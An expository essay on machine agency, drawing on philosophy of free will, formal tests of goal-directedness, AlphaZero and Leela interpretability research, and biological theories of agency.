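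List replies that what can happen depends on the level at which we describe the system. Suppose a woman is choosing between tea and coffee, and we describe her by what she believes and wants: she likes both, she slept badly, and the coffee costs more. Many different arrangements of her neurons fit this description, and some lead her to order tea while others lead her to order coffee. Either order is therefore possible given the description, even though only one is possible given the exact state of her brain. List holds that the alternatives that matter for free will are those at the higher level of beliefs and desires. A machine can have such alternatives too, since many exact states of its circuits may fit one description of its goals and information.

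A coin toss has two open outcomes if we ignore the exact force of the thumb, but the coin doesn't choose between them. One could object that the higher-level description likewise only seems to leave both options open because it leaves out so much. List can agree about the coin, because he claims that a system has alternatives if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent choosing between them, and nobody explains coins that way. The argument about levels therefore removes one reason for denying that a machine is an agent, but it cannot show that the machine is one, which depends on how best to explain what the machine does.

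Many philosophers would not need the argument. List cites a survey in which almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers said that free will is compatible with determinism, and some of them do not think free will requires alternatives.

An agent can be predictable. List uses himself as an example: he dislikes alcohol and always orders a soft drink in restaurants. His friends can predict this because they know his reasons, but he still chooses the drink. Unpredictability doesn't make something an agent either, as we saw with the knife wired to a coin-tossing device. It would be strange if adding random blunders to a chess program's play made it more of an agent.

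### The intentional stance

If agency depends on how best to explain a system, we need to know what makes one explanation better than another. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its maker intended, which is how we can know without opening an alarm clock that it will ring at seven. From the intentional stance, we work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires.

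The design stance suits preprogrammed procedures well. We could predict what a telephone menu will do by attributing wants to it, but a list of its options would be quicker and more accurate. A strong chess program's list of instructions is not much use to a human opponent, who does better to assume that the program will notice a threat to its queen and move the queen.

Dennett went further and treated predictive success as a definition. As List quotes him, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system. A common objection is that this makes agency depend on the observer. Martians who could predict every human movement from physics alone would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us, but we would surely still be agents. Dennett considered a case like this and replied that the Martians would miss a real pattern, since people in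 very different physical states can all be, say, ordering a hundred shares of the same company. This is a good reply, but it suggests that the pattern makes us agents, and that the usefulness of the intentional stance for prediction is only a sign of it.

List amends Dennett's view in roughly this direction. He treats the success of intentional explanations as *evidence* that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Physicists likewise believe in gravity because it explains so much, and they don't think it is just a convenient way of talking. On this view, we can be wrong about which things are agents. Heider and Simmel's viewers found it natural to say that one shape was chasing another, but the shapes did not move because of anything they had detected or wanted.

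List also thinks we should ascribe free will to a system only if viewing it as a choosing agent is clearly better than the alternatives. In his view, a chess computer doesn't meet this standard. We could say that it considers the legal moves and chooses the best one, but we could also describe it, without mentioning choices, as a device with a rule that takes each position to the next.

This seems hasty. Written out in full, the rule that takes each position to the next would be an unimaginably long table. The short version is that the program picks the move with the highest score, but that brings back the objective we were trying to do without. List acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote. His treatment of the thermostat is more convincing, because "if the room is below 20 degrees, turn on the heating" is just as short as "keep the room at 20 degrees".

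### Comparing goals with rules

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this kind of comparison into a calculation. They compare the hypothesis that a system is a device, whose inputs lead directly to its outputs by some rule, with the hypothesis that it is an agent, which has a goal and mostly picks whatever serves that goal best. The device hypothesis covers many possible rules, the agent hypothesis covers many possible goals, and each assigns a probability to the observed behaviour.

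Let D be the probability of the behaviour if the system is a device, and G its probability if the system is an agent. Orseau and colleagues start by treating the two hypotheses as equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

A hypothesis does badly if it spreads its probability over many behaviours that did not happen. In the most general version of the theory, rules that take longer to state also start with less weight. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, which a desire to reach the ground would not explain. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is at the other extreme. It could play well without looking ahead. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, but we can describe it as an agent by saying that it wants to win at Go.

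Orseau and colleagues tested the idea on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device picks each move based on what is in front of it and the direction of its last move. An agent heads for one of the balloons, with occasional mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the test favoured the device hypothesis by a factor of hundreds of millions. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the test favoured the agent hypothesis by about 900 to 1. The test also strongly favoured the agent hypothesis when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a simple rule would have been very unlikely to get it there at all.

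The results depend on which goals the researchers allow. They gave the agent hypothesis four possible goals, one for each balloon. If they had added "patrol this corner", the method might have classified the triangle running in circles as an agent. The method also compares only two hypotheses, so it can favour one even when neither fits. It gave a triangle that moved at random for 100 steps a 92 per cent probability of being a device, although the device hypothesis explained its path almost as badly as the agent hypothesis did. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tried the method only in small gridworlds like this one.

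A deeper problem is that the calculation uses only what the system actually did. Suppose a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The description "it wants to stop the water" fits everything the rock has done. To see what is wrong with that description, we have to ask what the rock would do if the pipe were wider.

### What if the heater cooled the room?

The rock example comes from *Discovering Agents*, in which Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The rock would sit in the wider pipe just as it sat in the old one, so it is not an agent. By contrast, a shop that sets its prices to make a profit would charge a different amount if it learned that its customers had become less willing to pay.

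Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. There is a 90 per cent chance that some cheese is on the right and a 10 per cent chance that it is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it means to go only 75 per cent of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it heads right, it gets the cheese either by arriving on the right when the cheese is there or by slipping left when the cheese is there instead:

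0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it heads left, its chance is only 0.30. If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the two numbers swap, and a mouse that has found this out will start heading left. The mouse would also change direction if we didn't move the cheese but made the ice so slippery that the mouse usually went the wrong way.

We can use the same kind of experiment to find out what the mouse is after. If we change the setup so that its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop responding to changes in the ice. This shows that it cared about being in the right-hand square only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for using the results of many such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that the procedure gives the correct answer under certain assumptions, including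 that the agents always choose optimally.

The mouse has to be able to find out about the change. If we moved the cheese once and the mouse had no way of knowing, even a very clever mouse would go the wrong way. Kenton and colleagues therefore imagine changes that last for many trials, so that anything that can learn from them has a chance to.

Suppose an electrician rewires a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. When the temperature drops below 20 degrees, the thermostat switches the heater on and keeps it on as the room gets colder. The thermostat never changes its rule, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it is not an agent. But if its designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would have built a thermostat that switched it on when the room was too *warm*. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so Kenton and colleagues count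 this larger system as an agent.

A scripted chess program, with a stored reply for each possible position, gives the same pair of results. If we change the rules so that the player who gets checkmated wins, the program will keep protecting its king and losing. If we count the programmers as part of the system, the replies would have been different, because they would have written a different script had they known about the new rule.

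A system trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards follow its own actions, may or may not be an agent. If it is still training when the rules change, its old moves stop earning rewards and it gradually learns new ones, so it is an agent. If its engineers have stopped the training and frozen the policy, it will keep trying to win under the old rules. Kenton and colleagues say that the training process is then the agent, while the learned policy by itself generally is not.

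| System | Change | The system alone | Including designers or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | Heater now cools | Not an agent | Agent: the designers would have reversed the rule |
| Scripted chess program | Being checkmated now wins | Not an agent | Agent: the programmers would have written other replies |
| Trained chess policy, now frozen | Being checkmated now wins | Not an agent | Agent: training would have produced another policy |
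| Chess system that keeps training | Being checkmated now wins | Agent, since training is part of the system | Agent |

The important difference between the middle two rows is what we add to the system. For the thermostat or the scripted program, we add the designers, who were already agents. The larger system passes the test because the designers would have noticed the change and responded to it. The rock would pass in the same way if we added a plumber who chose it to fit the pipe. For the frozen policy, we add the training process, which is more machinery. Engineers may have to restart it, but they don't have to work out how to play under the new rules. So a learned policy is connected to its goal through a process that adjusted to what worked, even if the policy has since stopped adjusting.

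Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This would apply to the digger wasp, if the story about her were true. She would fail the test as an individual, because nothing the experimenter did would change her routine. But if crickets regularly moved while unattended, natural selection might, over many generations, favour wasps with a different routine.

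The hand-written chess program that searches ahead is a harder case. It uses a stored description of the rules to work out where each move would lead. If we change the game so that getting checkmated wins, but don't change this description, the program will carry on as before. If we update the description, it will immediately start looking for ways to get checkmated, without anyone writing it a new strategy. Whether the program or its programmers adapted depends on whether we count the update as reprogramming or as telling the program the new rules, as we would tell a human player.

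The test also doesn't quite match the ordinary idea of being preprogrammed. Suppose a thermostat had an extra rule that swapped its "on" and "off" settings if the room had got colder after ten minutes of heating. It would cope with the rewired heater, so it seems to pass the test, even though its makers fixed all its responses in advance. But it would fail if we attached it to a fan that could warm the room only while the window was shut. This suggests that we should ask how many changes a system could cope with, especially changes that nobody planned for. A mouse can handle far more than the one change this thermostat can.

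The two formal approaches classify AlphaGo's frozen policy network differently. For Orseau and colleagues, it is a very clear agent because a goal describes its play so well. For Kenton and colleagues, it is generally not an agent unless the process that trained it is included. The first approach measures how well a goal describes what a system does, while the second tests whether the goal would still guide the system if its usual methods stopped working. If an agent is something that acts in pursuit of a goal, the second test seems closer to what we want to know, but it may be too strict. Within an ordinary game, the frozen network responds to every trap its opponent sets, which is far more than the rock does for the water.

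### Where does the system end?

These results changed when we changed what counted as part of the system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is unavoidable, because we can say whether something is an agent only relative to a frame, a set of prior choices about what to measure and how. They take four conditions for agency from other theorists and argue that each depends on such a choice. The conditions are that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its actions to its inputs in light of those goals.

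The boundary most clearly depends on how we describe the system. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. For the source of action, Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues' acknowledgment that their results depend on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning system with an "actor" that picks actions and a "critic" that predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, because the actor's only goal is to follow the critic's predictions and the critic's only goal is to predict accurately. A coarser model contains one agent whose goal is to get rewards.

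Having a goal doesn't by itself separate an agent from a preprogrammed procedure, because we can find a goal to fit any behaviour. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To rule these out, we need a further principle about which goals are meaningful, such as a preference for simple ones or Dennett's appeal to usefulness. Adaptation raises a similar question. A game-playing policy that gives different moves for different positions looks adaptive if any change in output counts, but it can also look fixed because it always gives the same move for the same position.

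Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and say that a formal proof is still to come. The argument seems to show that there is often more than one reasonable frame. It is less clear that they are right to call the choice between frames *arbitrary*. Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, but to find out whether a passenger is walking towards the front of a train, we should measure her velocity relative to the train. Similarly, what we want to know about a machine often determines where we should draw the boundary. If an engineer wants to know what a thermostat will do overnight while everyone is asleep, she should leave out its designers, since they won't be there to reverse the rule. If she wants to know why it switches on when the room is cold, she should include them, since it does so because they wanted a warm room.

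Frame-dependence is also no special reason to doubt that machines can be agents, because it applies to people too. We have to decide whether the stick counts as part of the person before we can say what the person did, but nobody concludes from this that people aren't agents.

It does help explain why Holtgrave's painter and the bystander disagree about the robot. The painter is thinking of a system that includes her. That system adapts when a command gives the wrong shade of blue, because she tries another command. The bystander is thinking of the robot alone, which may or may not be able to correct the blue without her. To find out, we would have to change the paints and see whether the robot corrects the color while she is out of the room.

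## What do chess-playing systems that invent strategies show?

People who think that AI systems are agents often point to programs that play board games. Some of these programs have found strong moves that human experts would not have suggested and that the programs' engineers did not expect. Whether this shows that the programs themselves were acting depends on how they found the moves, and the two most famous chess programs worked very differently.

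### Deep Blue and the hand-written formula

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a hand-written chess program, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains how such programs work, using the example of Stockfish, a later program with a very similar design.

Strong players and programmers choose the features of a position that they think matter, such as the pieces on each side, the safety of the king and how freely the pieces can move. Each feature φ gets a weight w, and the score of a position s is the weighted sum

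v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Beginners learn to count a pawn as one point, a knight or bishop as three and a queen as nine. A program with these weights scores giving up a queen for a knight and a bishop as a loss of three points. It will make the trade only if other features of the position offset the loss, or if its search finds a way to win something back.

Once the search has found one reply that ruins a move, it can skip the others, which saves a lot of work. It also plays out any captures before scoring a position, since a player who has just taken a pawn may be about to lose her queen.

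### How AlphaZero learned

AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no such formula. Silver, Hubert and colleagues, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published in 2018, describe how it learned. At its centre is a neural network that takes a position and produces two outputs:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p gives each move a probability, as a first guess about which moves are worth considering. The value v estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's adjustable numbers, written θ, start out random, so its guesses are useless at first.

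To choose a move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current position. In each simulation it favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions in earlier simulations, and that it has not yet tried often. Moves that keep turning out well get a growing share of the simulations. AlphaZero uses the final shares, written π, to pick the move it plays.

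AlphaZero plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is +1, 0 or −1. The training procedure then adjusts θ to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large if the network's prediction of the winner was wrong. The second is large if the network gave a low probability to moves that ranked highly after the search, and the third penalizes extreme values of θ. Because the search looks further ahead than the network's first guess, its results are usually better, and the network gradually learns to produce similar results without searching. The improved network then makes the next search better.

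Training for chess took about nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, and AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four. In a match of 1,000 games it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million. The programs ran on different kinds of hardware with unequal computing power, and Stockfish has since adopted a neural network of its own. But the match showed that a program could beat the best hand-written formula of its day without getting any chess strategy from people.

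### Moves that nobody taught

The most famous surprising move came from AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program that had started by learning from human games of Go. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. David Silver, who led the project, later said AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing that move at about one in ten thousand. It played the move anyway because its search rated the likely results highly.

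Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, quote Lee, who had thought of AlphaGo as merely a machine that calculated probabilities. After seeing the move, he said, "Surely AlphaGo is creative." He may have been right, but AlphaGo's probability calculations led it to the move.

AlphaZero rediscovered many common human openings during its training. It also gave up pieces for advantages that appeared only much later. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who had analysed thousands of its games with Natasha Regan, said that conventional programs can drift when there is nothing definite to calculate, but he thought AlphaZero played with a "very human sense of consistent purpose".

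Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describe a position in which AlphaZero plays White. A grandmaster who saw the position moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero instead chose to move the bishop to g5, where a black pawn could attack it by moving from h7 to h6, and then to retreat it to e3. This looks like a waste of time, since the only difference is that the black pawn now stands on h6.

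A few moves later in AlphaZero's line, though, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White is then three points down but better, because the pawn on h6 leaves the black king vulnerable. If the pawn were still on h7, White would be losing. So the detour makes sense only as preparation for the sacrifice.

It is hard to describe chess programs that invent strategies without talking about purposes. But Heider and Simmel's viewers also saw purposes in moving shapes, so we should look at what happens inside these programs.

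### Looking inside the network

DeepMind researchers and the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik studied whether AlphaZero's network had developed anything like human chess concepts (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*). They wrote a small function for each concept, such as one that gives 1 if a player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Then they tried to predict the function's value from the network's internal activity, using a simple formula called a probe. If a probe does well on new positions but poorly on an untrained network, training has made that information easier to extract.

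Many human concepts passed this test, including whether the king is in check and whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. McGrath and colleagues also estimated how much each type of piece contributed to the network's predictions of who would win. These values were close to the ones in beginners' books, even though AlphaZero was never given piece values.

The network learned the value of pieces first and concepts such as king safety later. Kramnik noticed the same order in games between versions from different stages of training. An early version that was poor at judging exchanges of pieces lost all 100 games against a version with twice as much training.

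McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and looked at its replies to the Ruy Lopez, a well-known chess opening. Two of the networks gave one standard defence a probability of about 90 per cent. The other two gave it less than 8 per cent and strongly preferred another defence, which human experts consider about equally good. This result bears directly on whether AlphaZero's makers fixed its play in advance, because the program and the rules of chess did not together determine which defence it would favour. But this doesn't mean that AlphaZero *chose* its favourite defence, since the difference may be due to the random numbers it started with.

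As McGrath and colleagues acknowledge, a probe can find information in a network without showing that the network uses it. To test whether the network does, researchers have to interfere with it and see whether its moves change.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the network that proposes moves in Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero, had learned to look ahead by itself. They switched off the engine's search and studied only this network. It might instead have relied entirely on rules of thumb about the current position, such as a preference for attacking two pieces at once with a knight.

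Researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that the chess network Leela solved but a weaker version of the network did not. In one, White gives up a knight, Black has to take it, and White then delivers checkmate with a rook. If Leela moves the knight because of what comes later, information about where the rook will land should affect its decision. To test this, they gave Leela a slightly different position, with a piece added or removed, and recorded its internal activity. They then copied the activity for a single square into the network while it worked on the original puzzle.

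In one layer of the network, overwriting the square where the later move would land reduced the odds of the right move by enough, on average, to turn a 50 per cent probability into 13 per cent. No other square had nearly as large an effect, except the square that differed between the positions and the square of the first move. A probe predicted the later move correctly 92 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that the network sometimes chooses a move partly because of what that move makes possible. Jenner and colleagues don't claim it does this in every position, and their puzzles contain an unusually high share of sacrifices. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and about several lines of play, though this varied a lot with the position.

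The network also does not always play the move it finds by looking ahead. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) identified the move that Leela's network ranked highest at each stage of processing. In 8,648 puzzles, it ranked the winning move highest at some intermediate stage and then dropped it, usually for a quieter one. Almost half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. The usual signs of look-ahead remained, and the network's estimate of the result was higher after the winning move in 97 per cent of cases. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's activity to weaken its bias towards safe play, it solved 72 per cent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

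A cautious human player might also see a sacrifice and be too afraid to play it. But the result means that we can't explain a particular move just by saying that the network can look ahead. We have to check whether looking ahead led to that move. Leela normally also runs a search, which gives it another chance to find the sacrifice.

### Lessons for grandmasters

If AlphaZero's surprising moves reflect something it has learned about chess, people might be able to learn it too. To test this, Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in the network's activity that were stronger in the continuations AlphaZero preferred than in the ones it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept the concepts that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, then removed those that human games explained as well as AlphaZero's did.

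Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
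| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because there were only four participants. They also say the grandmasters may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange moves in general. A comparison group that studied solutions based on different concepts would have helped to rule this out.

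The study suggests that the moves were not flukes, because people would struggle to learn anything from a fluke that they could use on the next puzzle. But people can learn from things that are not agents. George de Mestral invented Velcro after examining the burrs that stuck to his dog, and nobody takes this as evidence that burdock plants are agents.

### From novelty to agency

Chai and Railton use AlphaZero to answer the old complaint that algorithms only return what people put into them. They point out that its play improved as DeepMind removed human input, and see this as a case of learning, agency and autonomy supporting each other. This seems a sound answer to that complaint, because nobody put the detour with the bishop into AlphaZero, at least not in a form they could have recognised.

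Even if nobody else chose the move, it doesn't follow that AlphaZero chose it and is therefore an agent, because it's possible that nobody chose it. A program that plays random legal moves will occasionally produce a brilliant one that no one chose. Bats evolved a way to find insects in the dark by listening for echoes long before any engineer thought of sonar. This ability was new and extremely effective, but we don't normally think that evolution was trying to help the bats.

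In evolution, a mutation occurs regardless of what it will do for the bat. AlphaZero examines where a move is likely to lead before playing it, and the result affects whether it plays the move. If putting the pawn on h6 had not exposed Black's king, nothing in the search would have favored the detour. This is much closer to what we mean when we say that a person did one thing in order to achieve another.

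AlphaZero's search resembles evolution in that it tries out many continuations and keeps the ones that do well, so one could object that it is only a faster version of the same process. But AlphaZero tries them out in simulation, so a blunder there does no harm in the real game. Dennett called animals that can test their options this way "Popperian creatures", after Karl Popper's remark about letting our hypotheses die in our stead. A rat that hesitates at a fork in a maze and then takes the safer path may be doing something similar, and we would not deny that it acted just because it had considered the other path first.

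But if what matters for agency is choosing moves for their consequences, Deep Blue did that too, and originality matters little. A chess player who only uses openings from books, but knows what each move is for, is as much an agent as one who invents her own.

Novelty is still useful evidence because it helps rule out that a program is repeating stored moves. AlphaGo had learned from human games, but copying is a poor explanation for a move that it calculated a human would have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of playing.

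Deep Blue evaluated the consequences of its moves with a formula that expressed its makers' opinions about chess. If they had overrated bishops, it would have kept overrating them however many games it lost as a result. AlphaZero learned what helps a player win from the results of its own games, so if it overrated bishops early in training, it could lose games and correct the mistake. Both systems selected moves for their consequences, but people supplied much more of what Deep Blue needed to do so.

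### Rules, rewards and retirement

DeepMind still had to give AlphaZero the rules of chess, including which moves are legal and what counts as winning. Kasparov didn't invent the rules either, but he could stop playing, and he retired from professional chess in 2005. AlphaZero's network can only assign probabilities to chess moves, so it can't choose to stop playing. AlphaGo did resign a game against Lee Sedol, but only because its programmers had set it to resign when its estimated chance of winning fell too low.

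Having so few options makes AlphaZero's agency very narrow, if it has any, but doesn't show that it has none. A salmon probably can't decide to do anything other than swim upriver to spawn, but swimming upriver is still something it does. We might doubt that winning is really AlphaZero's own goal, since DeepMind chose it, but that doubt is about where goals come from rather than how many options a system has.

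DeepMind later built MuZero, a program that plays without being given most of the rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues described it in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020). MuZero searches ahead as AlphaZero does, but it has to learn for itself what would happen after each move. One part of its network turns the current position into an internal summary. Another part takes the summary and a possible move, and predicts the next summary and any reward. A third part uses each summary to suggest moves and estimate the final result.

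Training adjusts all three parts together so that their predictions match the rewards, outcomes and search results from actual games. The summaries only have to contain what is useful for planning, and they don't have to look like a chessboard. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and also worked well on 57 Atari video games.

Unlike the hand-written chess program, MuZero could update its own description of the rules during training by playing under new ones. DeepMind still gave it the result of each game and the legal moves in the current position, but not the legal moves in the positions it simulated.

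Samuel might have pointed out that people also wrote the learning rule. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues reported that a machine had discovered one. They trained many learning systems in many different environments. A second network took data from the systems' experience as input and determined how they should adjust their policies and predictions. The researchers' program repeatedly changed this network to increase the reward the systems earned. The resulting rule did better on the Atari games than any rule people had designed, and it also did well in environments not used to discover it.

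Samuel had allowed that a program could rewrite its own rules once someone had told it how, and Oh and colleagues did write the procedure that improved the learning rule. If someone built a machine to discover that procedure too, Samuel could point to whoever built the machine, but people did not design their own ways of learning either. These systems make it harder to say that people worked out the methods a machine uses to pursue its objective, although in all of them the reward still came from outside.

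### Losing to a worse player

Systems that learn by self-play also have surprising weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that learned largely by self-play. Their program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo when KataGo used enough search to play better than any human. Yet human amateurs could easily beat their program.

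The opposing program's best strategy was to let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. A person could learn this strategy and win without a computer's help.

The following year, Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of defending KataGo in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*: training it on examples of the trick, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of network. Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same idea.

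KataGo's losses don't rule out that it was trying to win. A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick several times its size is making a terrible mistake if it is trying to raise its own young, but it is still acting. The losses do show that we can't safely predict these programs just by asking what an excellent player would do, because an excellent player would have defended a large group that was about to die, and KataGo did not.

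They also show that a program can do little about a mistake after its training has stopped. A person who lost five Go games to the same trick would start to watch for rings of stones, but KataGo will keep losing to it until someone restarts its training, because its network is frozen.

### Away from the chessboard

AlphaZero is a good counterexample to the claim that a computer can only follow a strategy somebody gave it. AlphaZero also makes it plausible that a machine can choose actions for their consequences and learn from experience which consequences help achieve an objective. These abilities seem like important parts of pursuing a goal, and AlphaZero has them whether or not it is conscious.

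But AlphaZero learned to do this in very favourable conditions. Both players can see the whole board, the rules define the possible moves, and nobody disputes a checkmate. AlphaZero could also play millions of practice games without causing any harm. Someone running a hospital or raising a child has none of these advantages, and may not even know what all the options are. Even a different board game was too big a change for AlphaZero's networks. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, DeepMind used the same method for chess and Go, but a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

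We should be just as careful about using AlphaZero as evidence about language agents. The model inside a language agent has usually been trained first on an enormous amount of human writing, so a surprising plan may be adapted from something a person once wrote. AlphaZero's strategies can't be explained this way, because it trained without human games. To find out whether a language agent chose a plan because of its expected outcome, we would need to change the outcome and see whether the agent chooses differently, or interfere with the model as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela.

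## Why would agency require a natural niche?

Some philosophers and biologists would call a fox an agent but not AlphaZero, because a fox must catch prey to survive, while AlphaZero doesn't need to win games to continue existing. The idea that goals depend on having a niche began in the study of animal perception and was applied to computers much later.

### From ticks to cells

Jakob von Uexküll, a biologist who worked in Germany in the early twentieth century, used the German word *Umwelt* ("environment") to mean the world as it exists for a particular animal. His most famous example is the tick. It waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid, which comes from the skin of mammals, and then lets go. If it lands on something warm, it crawls to a patch without much hair and starts to feed. The colours and birdsong in the wood are not part of the tick's Umwelt because it can't detect them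 or do anything about them.

The American psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance", and in 1979 he suggested that a niche is a set of affordances. The surface of a pond supports a water strider but not a frog, so the two have different niches even if they live in the same pond. A niche in this sense is more about how an animal lives than where it lives. Gibson also thought affordances are real features of the world, so the surface would support the water strider even if the insect did not want to cross.

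In 2015 the philosopher of biology Denis Walsh used affordances to explain what an agent is. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, explains that on Walsh's account an agent has goals and a repertoire of possible responses, and its surroundings help or hinder it in using them. A cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left if the gazelle jumps left, and would have turned right if the gazelle had jumped right. An amoeba hunting other single-celled creatures shows the same pattern, although it has no brain.

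Walsh's account concerns the organism and its surroundings together. A sugar molecule has the same structure everywhere, but it is food only for something that can digest it. Fulda acknowledges that the account defines goals, repertoires and affordances in terms of each other and doesn't specify what a system must be like inside to have them.

Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, whose 2015 theory Fulda also discusses, start from an organism's internal organization. They describe a cell as a network of parts that maintain each other. Its membrane holds its enzymes together, and the enzymes help make the membrane's material. Moreno and Mossio call this "closure of constraints", because each part channels the cell's chemistry in a way that the other parts need. Their theory builds on the idea of autopoiesis, which Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the early 1970s. Autopoiesis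 is a living system's continual production of its own parts. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax that feeds it, but it doesn't build anything that holds it together.

For Moreno and Mossio, agency is the part of this self-maintenance that deals with the outside world. A bacterium's flagella carry it towards food, which it uses to build and power its parts, including the flagella. The bacterium's basic goal is to maintain itself. This fills the gap in Walsh's account, but it also greatly narrows what counts as a goal. Fulda objects that an animal can have the goal of eating a particular insect even though it will survive if the insect gets away.

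### Individuality, normativity and asymmetry

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned this way of thinking into a test for agency that can be applied to any system. They derive three conditions from the idea that an agent does something by itself, in some environment, according to a goal or norm.

*Individuality* means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A cell does this by making its own membrane, whereas a desk, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because somebody groups them. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent cannot depend on an observer to pick it out, because the observer is also an agent and would need another observer, and so on.

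*Normativity* means that the system can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. The tremors of Parkinson's disease come from a person's own body but serve none of her goals, so they are not actions.

*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the source of what it does to its surroundings. This is the hardest condition to pin down. One could say that an agent supplies the energy for its actions, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. One could instead measure whether changes in the agent tend to come before changes in the environment. But someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way for nearly the whole descent. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore look at who changes the terms of the interaction:

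dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they affect each other. The equations for S and E treat the agent and the environment alike. The equation for p breaks this symmetry because it describes the agent changing some of those conditions over a period T. The diver uses her muscles to go from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then pulls her down. A person who slips goes through the same change without causing it.

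Barandiaran and colleagues use a range of cases to show that a system needs to meet all three conditions:

| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
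| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

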